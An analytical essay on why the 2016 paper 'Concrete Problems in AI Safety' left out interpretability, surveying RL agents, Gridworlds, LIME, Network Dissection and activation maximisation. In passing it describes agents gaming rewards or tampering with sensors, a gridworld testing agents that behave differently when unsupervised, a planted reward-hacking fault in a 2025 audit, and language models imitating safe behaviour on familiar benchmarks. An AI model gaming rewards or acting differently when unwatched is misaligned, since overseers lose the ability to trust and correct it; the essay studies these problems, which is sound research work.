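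The line on transparency in section 8 doesn't support the tool explanation either. It appears in a list of related problems, which would be an odd place for something the authors saw only as a remedy, though the list is too loose to prove much.

### Ten remedies and no inspection

A list of failures can still include a tool as a remedy for one of them. Interpretability's absence from the remedies is therefore harder to explain this way than its absence from the headings.

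Reward hacking is the clearest case, because Amodei and colleagues offer ten suggestions for it and none is to examine the agent's network to find out what it has learned to pursue. Designers could, for example, cap the reward, so that no trick yields an enormous one. They could combine several different rewards, which may be harder to hack all at once. They could train the reward function in advance and then fix it, so that the agent cannot influence it. Or they could make the reward function a second agent, which searches for situations that the first agent rates as worth a high reward but a person would label as bad.

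One of them, called "model lookahead", comes fairly close. Some reinforcement learning agents plan with a model that predicts where a series of actions will lead. The designer could base the reward on these predictions instead of on the present situation. Once an agent has replaced its reward function, it is too late to penalise it, but the designer can penalise it for *planning* to do so. This resembles the feedback on process that Olah later favoured, except that the agent's plan is already a distinct part of the system. In a network without such a part, somebody would first have to use interpretability to find out whether there was a plan and where it was.

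The authors also had a reason to want better detection. They point out that reward hacking inside a larger system can often go unnoticed, and that an agent that has found an easy source of reward won't be inclined to stop.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" never claims that its ten suggestions are complete. It describes its approach to side effects and reward hacking as exploratory, because there was less earlier work to draw on, and it calls its ideas preliminary. A suggestion therefore didn't need to be well developed to be included. "Variable indifference", for instance, is the idea of somehow directing an agent's efforts around certain parts of the world, such as human behaviour, so that it doesn't try to manipulate them. The paper offers an intuition for this but no method. By contrast, looking at what a network has learned was already an established practice, and one of the paper's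 two lead authors was doing it.

### The 2025 audit

In a later review of Hubinger's post, Daniel Filan asked how much success the auditors in Olah's auditing game had had. An experiment described in Amodei's 2025 essay partly answers this question. A "red team" at Anthropic deliberately introduced a fault into a model, and several "blue teams" tried to figure out what was wrong. Several of the blue teams succeeded, and some of them made productive use of interpretability tools.

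The experiment's design is much like that of the 2019 game, but the fault is closer to the concerns of the 2016 paper. Amodei's example is a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, which is reward hacking, so the experiment is evidence that inspecting a model can help with one of the original five problems. Such an audit would be a sensible addition to the paper's ten suggestions against reward hacking.

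The evidence for interpretability is modest. Amodei doesn't say that the teams needed the tools to succeed, or that teams using them did better than the others. The blue teams also knew that something was wrong with the model, which developers usually don't know when they check a new one. Amodei claims only that the exercise provided some practical experience, and says that the methods still need to scale.

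## The view that the focus on reinforcement learning left it out

A second possible explanation is that the six authors were thinking mainly about agents trained by reinforcement learning, and that interpretability seemed to belong to another part of machine learning. The paper's cleaning robot moves around an office and changes things in it, whereas the networks that researchers were learning to look inside in 2016 mostly classified images, which does not change the objects pictured even when the label is wrong.

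### RL in the paper and in its authors' interests

Amodei and colleagues name three trends that make safety research more pressing: the growing promise of reinforcement learning, in which an agent and its environment continually affect each other; the move towards more complex agents and environments; and the increasing autonomy of AI systems. All three concern systems that act. They write that systems which only make recommendations to people, such as speech systems, typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm", whereas a machine that controls an industrial process can do harm that people can't necessarily correct.

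"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that some of its problems "only make sense in the context of RL". Its conclusion describes the paper's subject as accidents in machine learning systems "and particularly reinforcement learning agents".

This matches what Amodei was interested in at the time. In the August 2016 podcast that Conn introduced, he told Seth Baum, the interviewer, that over the last year he had become "particularly interested in reinforcement learning". He thought that more can go wrong, often in quite mundane ways, once a system controls physical things directly. He later told Wiblin that a focus on RL was probably one thing that set DeepMind and OpenAI, his new employer, apart from other institutions. A follow-up paper that he, Christiano and others published in 2017 was also about agents. In their method, a person repeatedly watches two video clips of an agent's behaviour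 and picks the better one, and the agent learns from these choices what to aim for. About half an hour of clicking was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

By 2019, Olah also thought that RL agents were generally more dangerous than models trained in other ways. When a reader asked in the comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* whether he was assuming this, he said yes, because he believed agents have "a much wider range of accident concerns". If he already thought so in 2016, it would have been natural for him to help write a paper about accidents that was mostly about agents, and to see his own pictures of image networks as a side topic.

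But the reader's question was about Olah's "microscope", which he had proposed as an alternative to building agents. So by 2019, the danger of agents was one of his reasons for wanting interpretability. It is hard to see why the same belief would have led him to leave it out three years earlier.

### Which of the five problems need an agent

If the focus on RL decided what went on the list, the five problems should all be problems about agents. Some of them are.

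Safe exploration is the problem most clearly tied to reinforcement learning. An engineer gives a supervised learner its examples, so it never has to try something to find out what happens. A robot helicopter that learns by reinforcement has to try different actions, and it can crash while it is learning.

The problem of negative side effects also assumes a system that acts. Amodei and colleagues state it for an RL agent, and their remedies would make little sense for a system that doesn't act, such as a classifier. One remedy is to penalise an agent's "empowerment", which measures how much control its possible actions give it over its future situation. They admit that this wouldn't quite work as it stands, since a button that cuts the power to a million houses gives an agent only one bit of empowerment.

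Reward hacking is harder to classify. Some cases, such as a robot covering up a mess or tampering with a sensor, require an agent that can act. But Amodei and colleagues also describe an algorithm that displays popular advertisements in larger type. The larger type attracts more clicks, which make the advertisement look even more popular, so a brief burst of interest can make it permanently dominant. Neither this algorithm nor the evolved circuit that turned into a radio was an RL agent. Reward hacking seems to need a process that strongly optimizes an imperfect measure of success, and RL is only one such process.

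Scalable oversight doesn't need an agent, although the paper discusses it mainly through semi-supervised RL. The paper also suggests "distant supervision", in which people give a system general hints instead of judging its decisions one at a time. For example, someone might tell a language system that sentences contain at least one noun on average, instead of labelling the words in every sentence. Amodei and colleagues note that work on this has so far dealt with simpler settings than agents and would need to be extended.

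Distributional shift fits this view worst. Most of the paper's section on it concerns models that predict an output *y* from an input *x*. One method assumes that the correct output for each input stays the same and only the mix of inputs changes. Engineers can then estimate how well the model will perform in the new conditions by weighting each training example by p\*(x)/p₀(x), the frequency of its input in those conditions divided by its frequency in training. The method becomes unreliable when the new conditions differ greatly from training, because a few examples then get very large weights.

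The section's examples include a medical classifier that gives a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody checks it, and a language model that produces offensive text. The first proposed experiment is to build a speech recogniser that signals when it is uncertain about noisy or accented speech. RL agents appear only briefly, as systems that could gather more information when uncertain, for instance by moving closer to a speaker they can't hear well.

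Two of the five problems clearly need an agent, one usually involves an agent, and two arise without one. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that it focuses on "either RL agents or supervised learning systems". Amodei's own worries began with a speech recogniser and a photo classifier, both supervised. If a photo classifier's confident mistakes were within the paper's scope, research into how photo classifiers work can't have been out of scope just because they don't act.

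### Looking inside game-playing networks

By 2016, several groups had already examined networks trained by RL, so this view also depends on a false assumption that researchers at the time could only look inside classifiers.

The first sentence of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites one such group, though only as an example of progress in playing video games. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues described the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games from the images on the screen. A DQN estimates how much reward it can expect from each available action. Mnih and colleagues also recorded the network's activations, the outputs of its artificial neurons, and plotted them using t-SNE, a technique that turns long lists of numbers into points on a map and is designed to put similar lists close together. Each point is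 a moment in a game, and neighbouring points are moments that the network represents in similar ways.

*Policy Distillation* (2015) includes maps of the same kind for a single network that had learned from ten Atari games. The points clustered by game in both the first and last layers, but they varied more within each game in the last layer.

Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) went much further in *Graying the black box*. Their paper first appeared in February 2016, four months before "Concrete Problems", which doesn't cite it. They trained DQNs on three Atari games and mapped 120,000 game states, using 512 activations from the network's last hidden layer for each state. They then coloured the maps by features such as the ball's position or the remaining oxygen, to work out what each group of points had in common. They also made saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect the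 network's estimates.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The map showed that the agent had learned to dig a tunnel through the left side of the wall, then keep the ball above the bricks for as long as it could. One group of points came from a bug in the game that let the ball through before the tunnel was finished. The agent had learned to value those moments as highly as the ones with a finished tunnel.

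In Seaquest, a submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers. The agent scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. The saliency maps suggested that this was partly because the network sometimes failed to detect divers, and the agent sometimes shot at divers the network had detected.

Two of their other findings are close to problems on the 2016 list. In Pac-Man, a bonus box appears from time to time and is worth 100 points, while an ordinary brick is worth one. DQN training clips large rewards, however, so the agent had little reason to care about the box, and its network gave a low value to moments when the box was on the screen. This is a small example of a wrong objective. (Capping the reward is also one of the paper's ten suggestions against reward hacking, so the example shows what that remedy can cost.)

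Zahavy and colleagues also found that the network's estimates in Breakout depended partly on the pixels that showed the score. The game has two screens of bricks, which differ only in the score the player has already built up. The best agents of the time scored around 450 of the 896 available points, or about one screen's worth. Zahavy and colleagues suspected that agents did badly on the second screen because the score was unfamiliar, even though the bricks were the same. If they were right, this was a case of distributional shift, and they had found its cause by examining the network. They suggested training an agent that couldn't see the score, but hadn't yet tried it.

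Zahavy and colleagues had reasons for doing the work that would have fitted easily into a safety paper. People were becoming interested in using deep RL for self-driving cars and medicine, and the group thought researchers would first need "greater confidence on what the agent is learning".

These methods were limited because the researchers themselves had to choose useful features for each game and then interpret the maps. Anyone watching the Seaquest agent could also have seen it shoot a diver, even without a map. The finding about the score is more impressive, because an agent that reads the score and one that ignores it could play the first screen identically.

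### How far behind the work on agents was

The RL explanation is partly right, because research on looking inside agents did lag behind research on image networks. Zahavy and colleagues wrote that RL researchers had mostly used simpler models and so were less familiar with visualisation. They also lacked the tools to analyse what an agent had learned, which left them with "black box testing".

The technique Olah was best known for, activation maximisation, also transferred badly. In this technique, researchers search for an input that makes a chosen neuron or output respond as strongly as possible. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) includes an attempt to do this with networks trained to play Seaquest. The resulting image seemed to contain recognisable features, such as the submarine's position and the seabed, for a newer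 algorithm called Rainbow but not for a DQN.

*Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) is more pessimistic. It called this kind of visualisation "relatively unexplored" in deep RL and reported no earlier use of activation maximisation, so it seems to have missed the Seaquest images from a few months before. When applied to RL networks, the usual methods produced images that looked nothing like a possible game screen, so the paper had to develop its own method. In his 2019 comments, Olah listed RL among the usual reasons to doubt that his progress on image networks would carry over to other models, and he called the concern pretty reasonable.

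But researchers found these difficulties two or three years after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". In June 2016, it was still an open question whether activation maximisation would work on a game-playing agent. A researcher could have tested this on an Atari game, and the paper already proposes Atari experiments for scalable oversight. The gap between what researchers could do with image networks and what they could do with agents might just as easily have been a reason to list interpretability as an open problem.

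The best evidence for the RL explanation is Amodei's answer when Wiblin asked him in 2017 which problems were important apart from the five in the paper. He first named transparency, calling it "one thing we didn't discuss in the paper" (he either forgot the line in section 8 or didn't count it). He explained it as working out why a neural network does what it does, which people "could eventually extend" to why an RL system acts as it does. The word "eventually" suggests that he expected researchers to interpret other kinds of network first and agents later.

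However, Amodei didn't say that this was why the paper left interpretability out, and the benefit he went on to describe applies as much to a photo classifier as to an agent such as a robot. He said that if people could break down a network's decisions, they could check that it wasn't doing the right thing for the wrong reasons, which might lead it to do the wrong thing in other circumstances.

The focus on reinforcement learning (RL) probably made interpretability less prominent in the authors' minds, since they were writing about robots and the best-known interpretability results were pictures from image networks. But this focus can't explain the omission by itself, because the list included distributional shift, which was discussed with hardly any mention of agents, and researchers had already found faults by looking inside agents. Designers would also especially want to inspect an agent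 before switching it on if it could do irreversible harm. The focus on RL would have kept interpretability out only if the authors also believed that the available methods weren't yet much use for making agents safe.

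## The view that it offered no ready experiments or measures

Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that researchers could start experimenting on right away, and they ended each of their five problem sections with suggested experiments. Perhaps they had none to suggest for interpretability and didn't know how to tell whether one had worked, even if they thought the subject was important and relevant to agents too.

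### The five experiments

In the side effects experiment, the agent succeeds if it moves its block across the room without breaking a vase. The next step would be to test the agent in real environments, and the final test would be whether it still avoided side effects in completely new tasks.

For reward hacking, Amodei and colleagues suggest better versions of the "delusion box", which lets an agent in a simulated world distort its own perceptions. The agent then appears to earn a high reward although nothing in the world has improved. Such a box can be attached to any RL environment, but they preferred worlds where it would arise naturally, such as a physics simulation detailed enough for the agent to alter the light around itself. An agent passes if it achieves the real objective in many such worlds without being fooled by the box.

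"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes experiments on scalable oversight that start with very simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. The agent sees its reward on a random 10% of its attempts, to test whether it can learn nearly as quickly as an agent that always sees it. The paper predicts that it can. Atari games would come next, with the agent asking for its score at a few useful moments, such as when an enemy ship blows up in Space Invaders. After that, a person might supply the rewards for a robot learning to walk.

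For safe exploration, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed a suite of small environments with many different hazards, each predictable enough that a clever agent could avoid it. Helicopter competitions and Mars rover simulations already tested this to some extent, but an agent can learn the quirks of one kind of danger. The suite would serve as a benchmark, a shared test for comparing methods, and the goal was a single design that avoided catastrophe in every environment.

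For distributional shift, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed a speech recogniser that would be well calibrated on noisy or accented speech, even if it transcribed that speech poorly. About 70% of the words it transcribed with 70% confidence, for example, should be right. Its performance on ordinary speech must not suffer.

In experiments on the five problems, the experimenters have information that the system lacks, such as how many vases broke or what the speaker said, and they can turn it into a score. It is less clear what information they would have in an experiment on interpretability. Someone who already knew how a network recognised dogs could mark other people's explanations against the right answer, but people wanted explanations because nobody knew.

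### No agreed meaning

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a workshop paper from the same month as "Concrete Problems", Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant. Some meant that people could understand how the model worked. This could mean that a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, that each part of the model had an intuitive meaning, or that theorists could prove things about the training algorithm. Others meant only that someone could produce a useful explanation afterwards, such as a sentence, a picture or a list of similar cases. People explain their own decisions this way, although nobody can follow how their brains work.

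Lipton put the *Inceptionism* technique in the second group, among the visualisations researchers use to try to find out "qualitatively" what a model has learned. Olah's best-known work therefore produced images but no numerical score.

Lipton also suggests why interpretability was hard to score. The usual measures of a supervised model use only its predictions and the correct answers. If these measures captured everything people cared about, nobody would ask for an interpretation as well. People ask for one when, for example, the formal objective doesn't capture the real goal, or the model will be used in conditions unlike those of its training. These cases closely resemble two of the difficulties in "Concrete Problems", wrong objectives and distributional shift, so Lipton's argument also gives a good reason to connect interpretability with accidents.

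In February 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim still found "little consensus" on what interpretability was or how to evaluate it for benchmarking, although a search turned up more than 20,000 publications on it from the previous five years. They thought researchers largely relied on knowing it when they saw it (*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*).

In "Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning", Doshi-Velez and Kim give safety as one reason to want interpretability, and they cite "Concrete Problems" as an example of the growing interest in safety. They argue that a complex system can't be tested completely, because nobody can list all the situations in which it might fail. If the system can explain its reasoning, people can at least check whether that reasoning is sound.

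Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three ways to evaluate an explanation. The most direct is to test it in a real job, for example by giving doctors a model's explanations while they diagnose patients and seeing whether they catch more errors. This is slow and expensive. A cheaper way is to give ordinary people a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation and an input. The third way is to measure a formal stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of variables a model uses. This needs no human subjects, but someone first has to show that the stand-in reflects what people can understand.

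The prediction task is probably the best candidate for the missing experiment. Researchers could show people an explanation of the cleaning robot's network and a room they hadn't seen before, then ask what the robot would do there. If they predicted the broken vase more often than people who had only watched the robot work, they would have learned something from the explanation. The idea wasn't new. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that a common test for topic models, which find themes in collections of documents, is a version of this task, and they trace that test to a 2009 paper. The task does need human subjects, which makes it much less convenient to run than a simulation that counts broken vases.

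### AI Safety Gridworlds

The best support for this view comes from a group at DeepMind, Google's sister AI lab, who built a suite much like the one "Concrete Problems" had asked for. Three of the group, Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg, had given the six authors detailed feedback on their paper.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, presented nine tiny worlds, each a grid of at most ten cells by ten, in which an agent moves one cell at a time. They cover eight problems:

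| Problem | What happens in the gridworld |
|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility | The agent can press a button that stops people from interrupting it |
| Side effects | The shortest route pushes a box into a corner, where it gets stuck |
| Absent supervisor | A short cut brings a punishment only when the supervisor is present |
| Reward gaming | A boat can score by going back and forth instead of racing; in a second world, a bucket over the agent's head makes every tomato plant look watered |
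| Self-modification | Drinking whisky earns a small reward but makes the agent move mostly at random |
| Distributional shift | The edges of a lava lake have moved since training |
| Robustness to adversaries | A friend, an enemy or chance decides which box holds the reward |
| Safe exploration | A robot that isn't waterproof has to learn its way across an island without touching the water |

Each world has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden performance score that reflects what the designers want. In the side effects world, the agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each step. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this world, reports that an agent that pushes the box into the corner earns 45, while one that takes the longer, careful route earns 43. But the hidden score deducts 10 for the stuck box, so the careless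 agent's performance is 35. Leike and colleagues trained two standard RL algorithms on all nine worlds. With some tuning, both became good at collecting the visible reward, but they did badly on the hidden score in the worlds where the two differed.

The absent supervisor world is a simple test for deceptive behaviour, and Leike and colleagues compare the problem to Bostrom's treacherous turn. The test works because the experimenters decide when the supervisor is present, and the agent is too simple to suspect that they are always watching.

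"AI Safety Gridworlds" also says that it had to omit some safety problems, and it names interpretability first. It omits interpretability because the problem is "more difficult to specify" as a gridworld, not because it is unimportant. A gridworld scores what an agent does, whereas an interpretability experiment has to score what somebody learns about the agent. This view attributes the same reason to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and the people who gave it for the gridworlds knew that paper well.

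However, Leike and colleagues also left out scalable oversight because it was hard to fit into a grid. Amodei and colleagues had made it one of their five problems and had found experiments for it, so that difficulty can't have ruled a problem out in 2016.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) continued the line of benchmarks with a suite for comparing how well agents avoid serious mistakes while learning. In this respect, the problems on the 2016 list turned out to be as ready for experiment as hoped.

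### Problems that had no measure either

The lack of an established measure didn't keep other problems off the list. Amodei and colleagues included reward hacking, for example, even though they say earlier work on it had been mainly theoretical. They add that it would help to design experiments that could bring it about.

Side effects were also hard to define, much as Lipton found interpretability to be. A designer who wants to penalise an agent for changing its environment has to decide what counts as change, and Amodei and colleagues admit that a spinning fan could be described as either constant or constantly changing. They didn't need to settle this before proposing an experiment, because anyone can tell whether a vase is broken. Researchers could have approached interpretability the same way, by choosing a case where everyone agreed on what a good explanation should reveal.

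Having a good measure wasn't enough to get a subject onto the list, either. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that privacy and fairness researchers had already formally defined their criteria, which allowed rigorous research to flourish. Yet both subjects are in section 8 of "Concrete Problems" with transparency. "Concrete Problems" sets them aside for a separate reason, which is that they aren't mainly about accidents.

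### Huskies and wolves

Researchers had already run an experiment on explanations and measured the results four months before "Concrete Problems" appeared. In February 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin) introduced LIME, a method for explaining a single prediction by any classifier. The paper isn't among the four references on transparency in "Concrete Problems".

To explain why a model gave a picture a certain label, LIME divides the picture into patches, greys out different selections of them and records how the model's output changes. It then fits a much simpler model to the results, giving more weight to versions that are closer to the original picture. The simple model shows which patches counted most towards the label. Formally, the explanation of an input x is the simple model g that minimises

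L(f, g, Πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, Πₓ measures how close other inputs are to x, L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The explanation should be faithful to the model around that one input and short enough for a person to read.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on a wolf-or-husky classifier that they had deliberately trained badly. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were right, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

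Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards only 3 trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow.

The study is small, as the researchers acknowledge, and it had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look. But because the researchers had planted the fault themselves, they knew what a good explanation should reveal and could count how many people found it. Olah's later auditing game also relies on planted faults.

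Another of their experiments is even closer to "Concrete Problems". They trained a classifier to tell online messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on messages held back from training. It relied partly on accidental patterns in the data, such as the word "Posting", which appeared almost entirely in messages about atheism. The researchers then removed many of these clues and trained a second classifier, which was right 88.6% of the time. But on web pages from elsewhere, the first classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%, while the second's was 69.0%. Anyone choosing by accuracy on the held-back messages would have picked the worse classifier. After seeing explanations of both, people recruited online who weren't experts in machine learning were good at picking the better one.

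This was a failure under distributional shift that ordinary testing had missed, and it would have fitted easily among the experiments at the end of that section. It seriously weakens the claim that there were no experiments for interpretability. But it doesn't show that anyone could have scored Olah's own kind of work, because LIME treats the model as a black box and never examines its neurons.

### A score for neurons

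That kind of score arrived in April 2017, ten months after "Concrete Problems". Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured how well individual neurons in image networks matched concepts that people have words for, such as lamps, grass or the colour red. They used a large collection of pictures in which people had labelled the concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they marked the parts of the pictures where it responded most strongly (the top 0.5% of its responses) and compared these with the labels. The score is

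IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

added up over the pictures, where M is the area the neuron marks and L is the area with the label. It is 1 if the two areas match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector for a concept if it scored more than 0.04. This is a low bar, but they report that other thresholds left the ranking of networks unchanged.

Bau and colleagues used this score to test whether a neuron's apparent meaning was an illusion. Earlier research had suggested that random mixtures of neurons were just as meaningful as single ones. They took a layer of 256 neurons and mixed their outputs with a random rotation, which loses no information and doesn't change how well the network can classify pictures. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Single neurons were therefore more meaningful than random mixtures, and two networks could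 be equally accurate but differ greatly in how well their neurons matched human concepts.

They also asked people to check the labels. In the last layer they tested, people thought that 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones described what the neuron responded to. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

A follow-up paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), describes the method as turning "qualitative visualizations" into measurements. Olah's pictures had lacked such measurements, and the fact that the method appeared so soon suggests that a measure was within reach in 2016. In an earlier study that Bau and colleagues built on, people had judged by eye whether single neurons detected objects. A section on interpretability in "Concrete Problems" could have proposed automating those judgements.

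It is less clear how the score would have helped with safety. A neuron scores low if it detects something the collection has no label for. The collection labels things like lamps and grass, so a neuron that detected "nobody is watching" would score low. Even a high score shows only that a neuron matches a labelled concept, not that knowing this would help anyone prevent an accident.

### Measuring interpretability now

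In *Zoom In* (2020), an article on how neurons in image networks combine into small algorithms, Olah and his colleagues wrote that the field still had no "shared sense of how to evaluate work in interpretability". Some researchers wanted an interpretability benchmark, and others wanted user studies. Olah and his colleagues preferred to think of the field as a natural science, like biology, according to a summary in Dynamically Typed's *Distill*. If Olah already thought this way in 2016, he might have found it awkward to present interpretability as a benchmark problem, but he wouldn't have seen that as a defect.

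Other researchers kept asking for more rigour. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) drew lessons from methods that people had adopted before discovering their technical faults. Benchmarks for interpretability eventually appeared, including *FIND* (2023), which evaluates methods by how well they describe functions. But a 2024 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online collection of interpretability research, warns that researchers in young fields don't yet know which summary statistics to use, and that numbers can hide the complexity under study.

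The 2025 audit that Amodei described measures something more practical, namely whether a team can find a fault planted in a model. It is essentially the husky study with a far more capable model and a fault that matters for safety. The results are easy to count, but measuring how much the interpretability tools helped would require other teams to attempt the same task without them.

Researchers still use the behavioural tests too. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* tests agents on five of the Gridworlds and on office tasks with the same dangers, such as a database migration. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives language models the nine worlds as text and, like Leike and colleagues, reports the visible reward and the hidden score separately where they differ.

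A language model might recognise a Gridworld and merely imitate safe behaviour, a difficulty that did not arise with the simple agents of 2017. The second paper therefore aimed to have the models explore each world as if it were new. The hidden score can't distinguish imitated safe behaviour from the real thing, the same weakness that "Concrete Problems" acknowledged in its trip wires.

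## The view that it looked too hard to be useful for safety

Even with a suitable experiment and a way to score it, Amodei and colleagues might have thought interpretability had low tractability, meaning that more work on it was unlikely to bring useful progress, at least on preventing accidents. Image networks in 2016 had tens of millions of adjustable numbers, and the best-known tools for looking inside them produced strange, dreamlike pictures.

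Whether that would have been a reasonable judgement depends on what the tools could do at the time. The four works that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites under "Transparency" are a fair sample of those tools.

### How activation maximisation works

Three of the four works use activation maximisation. The fourth, Olah's *Visualizing Representations*, is about ways of displaying high-dimensional data. Olah hoped these methods would be building blocks for understanding neural networks.

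The obvious way to find out what a neuron in an image network detects is to run thousands of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. This can leave the answer unclear, because photographs contain more than one thing. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a neuron that responds to a lawn mower on grass. You can't tell from the photograph whether the neuron would respond to the mower without the grass.

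Activation maximisation builds a new picture instead. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, trace the idea to a 2009 report by Dumitru Erhan and others, and write it as a search for the picture x\* where

x\* = argmaxₓ (aᵢ(x) − R(x))

Here aᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i when the network is given the picture x, and R(x) is a penalty for pictures that look unnatural. The search goes like this:

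1. Start with random noise. In the network that Yosinski and colleagues used, a picture is 227 pixels by 227 in three colours, or about 155,000 numbers.
2. Run the picture through the network and record the activation of the chosen neuron.
3. Work out, for each of the 155,000 numbers, how much a slight increase would raise or lower the activation. This is the gradient, ∂aᵢ/∂x.
4. Change all the numbers a little in the direction that raises the activation.
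5. Make the picture slightly more natural, for example by blurring it, and go back to step 2.

Training uses much the same calculation, but training adjusts the network and leaves the pictures alone, while here the network stays fixed and the picture changes. In practice, Yosinski and colleagues replaced the penalty R with a small correction r after each step, so that one round of the search is

x ← r(x + η ∂aᵢ/∂x)

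where η is the size of the step.

Without the correction, the search finds pictures that strongly activate the neuron but look like nothing recognizable, full of extreme pixel values, fine repetitive patterns and fragments with no overall structure. This happens because almost all possible pictures look unnatural, and many of them also produce high activations.

Yosinski and colleagues combined four corrections, three of them new. The older one shrinks all the pixel values a little, so that a few extreme ones can't dominate. The new ones blur the picture, blank out its faintest pixels, and blank out the pixels that contribute least to the activation. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that complemented each other. They report that you can guess the class nearly any output neuron stands for from a set of its pictures.

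A year later, Nguyen and colleagues got much more realistic results by having a second network learn what natural pictures look like. This generator, G, turns a short code y into a picture, G(y). The search then runs over codes instead of pixels, for the code that maximises

Φₕ(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

where Φₕ is the activation of the neuron h under study and λ sets the strength of a small penalty on large codes. The generator can hardly produce anything but fairly realistic pictures, so the search can't wander off into meaningless patterns.

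Nguyen and colleagues asked whether the realism came from the network under study or from the generator. To find out, they trained three more networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. For one network they cut the altered photographs into quarters and shuffled the pieces, for another they swapped the colours, and for the third they blurred the images. With the same generator, the neurons for the altered classes yielded pictures with cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out details. So the pictures reflected what each network had learned, and not just the generator's own tendencies.

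### The dumbbells

The method's best-known result is in *Inceptionism*. Mordvintsev and colleagues explain that engineers train a network on examples and hope it learns what matters about a thing and ignores the rest. A fork, for instance, needs a handle and two to four tines but can be any size or colour. *Inceptionism* suggests checking what a network has learned about forks by generating its picture of one.

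When they did this for dumbbells, the pictures showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They only required the picture to have statistics like those of natural images, such as similar neighbouring pixels, and this doesn't favour arms. The arms must have appeared because they raised the activation of the dumbbell neuron, so the network had learned to treat an arm as part of the evidence for a dumbbell. Mordvintsev and colleagues guess that its training images may never have included a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

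In the terms of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", this is a warning about distributional shift. If dumbbells always come with arms in the training data, a network can score well on that data and then do badly on a rack of dumbbells in a shop. An engineer who sees the generated picture can suspect this before the network is deployed, and can collect photographs of dumbbells without arms. Mordvintsev and colleagues write that visualisation can help correct "these kinds of training mishaps".

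However, the post doesn't report testing the network on dumbbells without arms or retraining it, so the prediction about the shop rack is plausible but untested. The mistake was also easy to spot because anyone can recognise an arm.

Nguyen and colleagues gave a more complete example in their supplementary material, where the six authors may not have noticed it. They used their method to generate videos for a network that sorts clips into 101 human activities. The generated videos jumped about from frame to frame, which suggested that the network did not use the order of the frames. When they shuffled the frames of a real video, the network's answer barely changed. Such a network would struggle to tell someone sitting down from someone standing up, and this weakness might never show in its score on a standard test. They proposed retraining the network to take account of the order.

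### The case that it was too hard

These findings are useful, but they are far from showing that a system is safe. A generated picture shows what a neuron responds to most strongly, but not how the network computes that response from earlier layers, or what the network will do with an ordinary picture that the neuron responds to only moderately. Yosinski and colleagues based their network on AlexNet, which has 60 million trained parameters, and none of the four works offered a way to use those parameters to explain what the network does.

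Even the modest claim that a neuron detects a certain thing could be wrong. Yosinski and colleagues found one group of neurons that responded mostly to dogs' faces. The nine photographs that activated the group most were all of dogs. But it also responded to flowers on a blanket, which appeared partly in the generated pictures and in none of the nine photographs. Ruling out dangerous behaviour requires knowing everything a neuron responds to, and there was no way to tell when that list was complete.

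The method also relied on human taste, because researchers chose the corrections that gave the most recognisable pictures. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how recognisable a picture was and how strongly the neuron responded to it, so the pictures people can make sense of are a selection from a much larger set that excites the neuron about as well.

Daniel Filan turned this into an objection in a review posted under *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Filan argued that if a wide enough search yields bizarre pictures that don't look like anything, researchers don't really understand what the neurons represent. Filan thought the strongest argument against interpretability work had long been that it might not be tractable, and doubted that people could understand powerful AI systems.

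Hubinger's post had offered some reassurance on this. It suggested that moderately superhuman systems would have crisp concepts that people could understand, since better image classifiers seemed to have more human-like concepts. Filan replied that a concept can be easy to understand and still be hard to find. People have plenty of simple concepts, but neuroscientists can't read the details of all of them off the brain's wiring and chemistry. Filan also brought up the game of Go. Strong open-source Go programs had been available for a couple of years, and players had learned a lot from watching their moves, but Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that anyone had got by looking inside them. (Filan allowed that this might be for lack of trying.)

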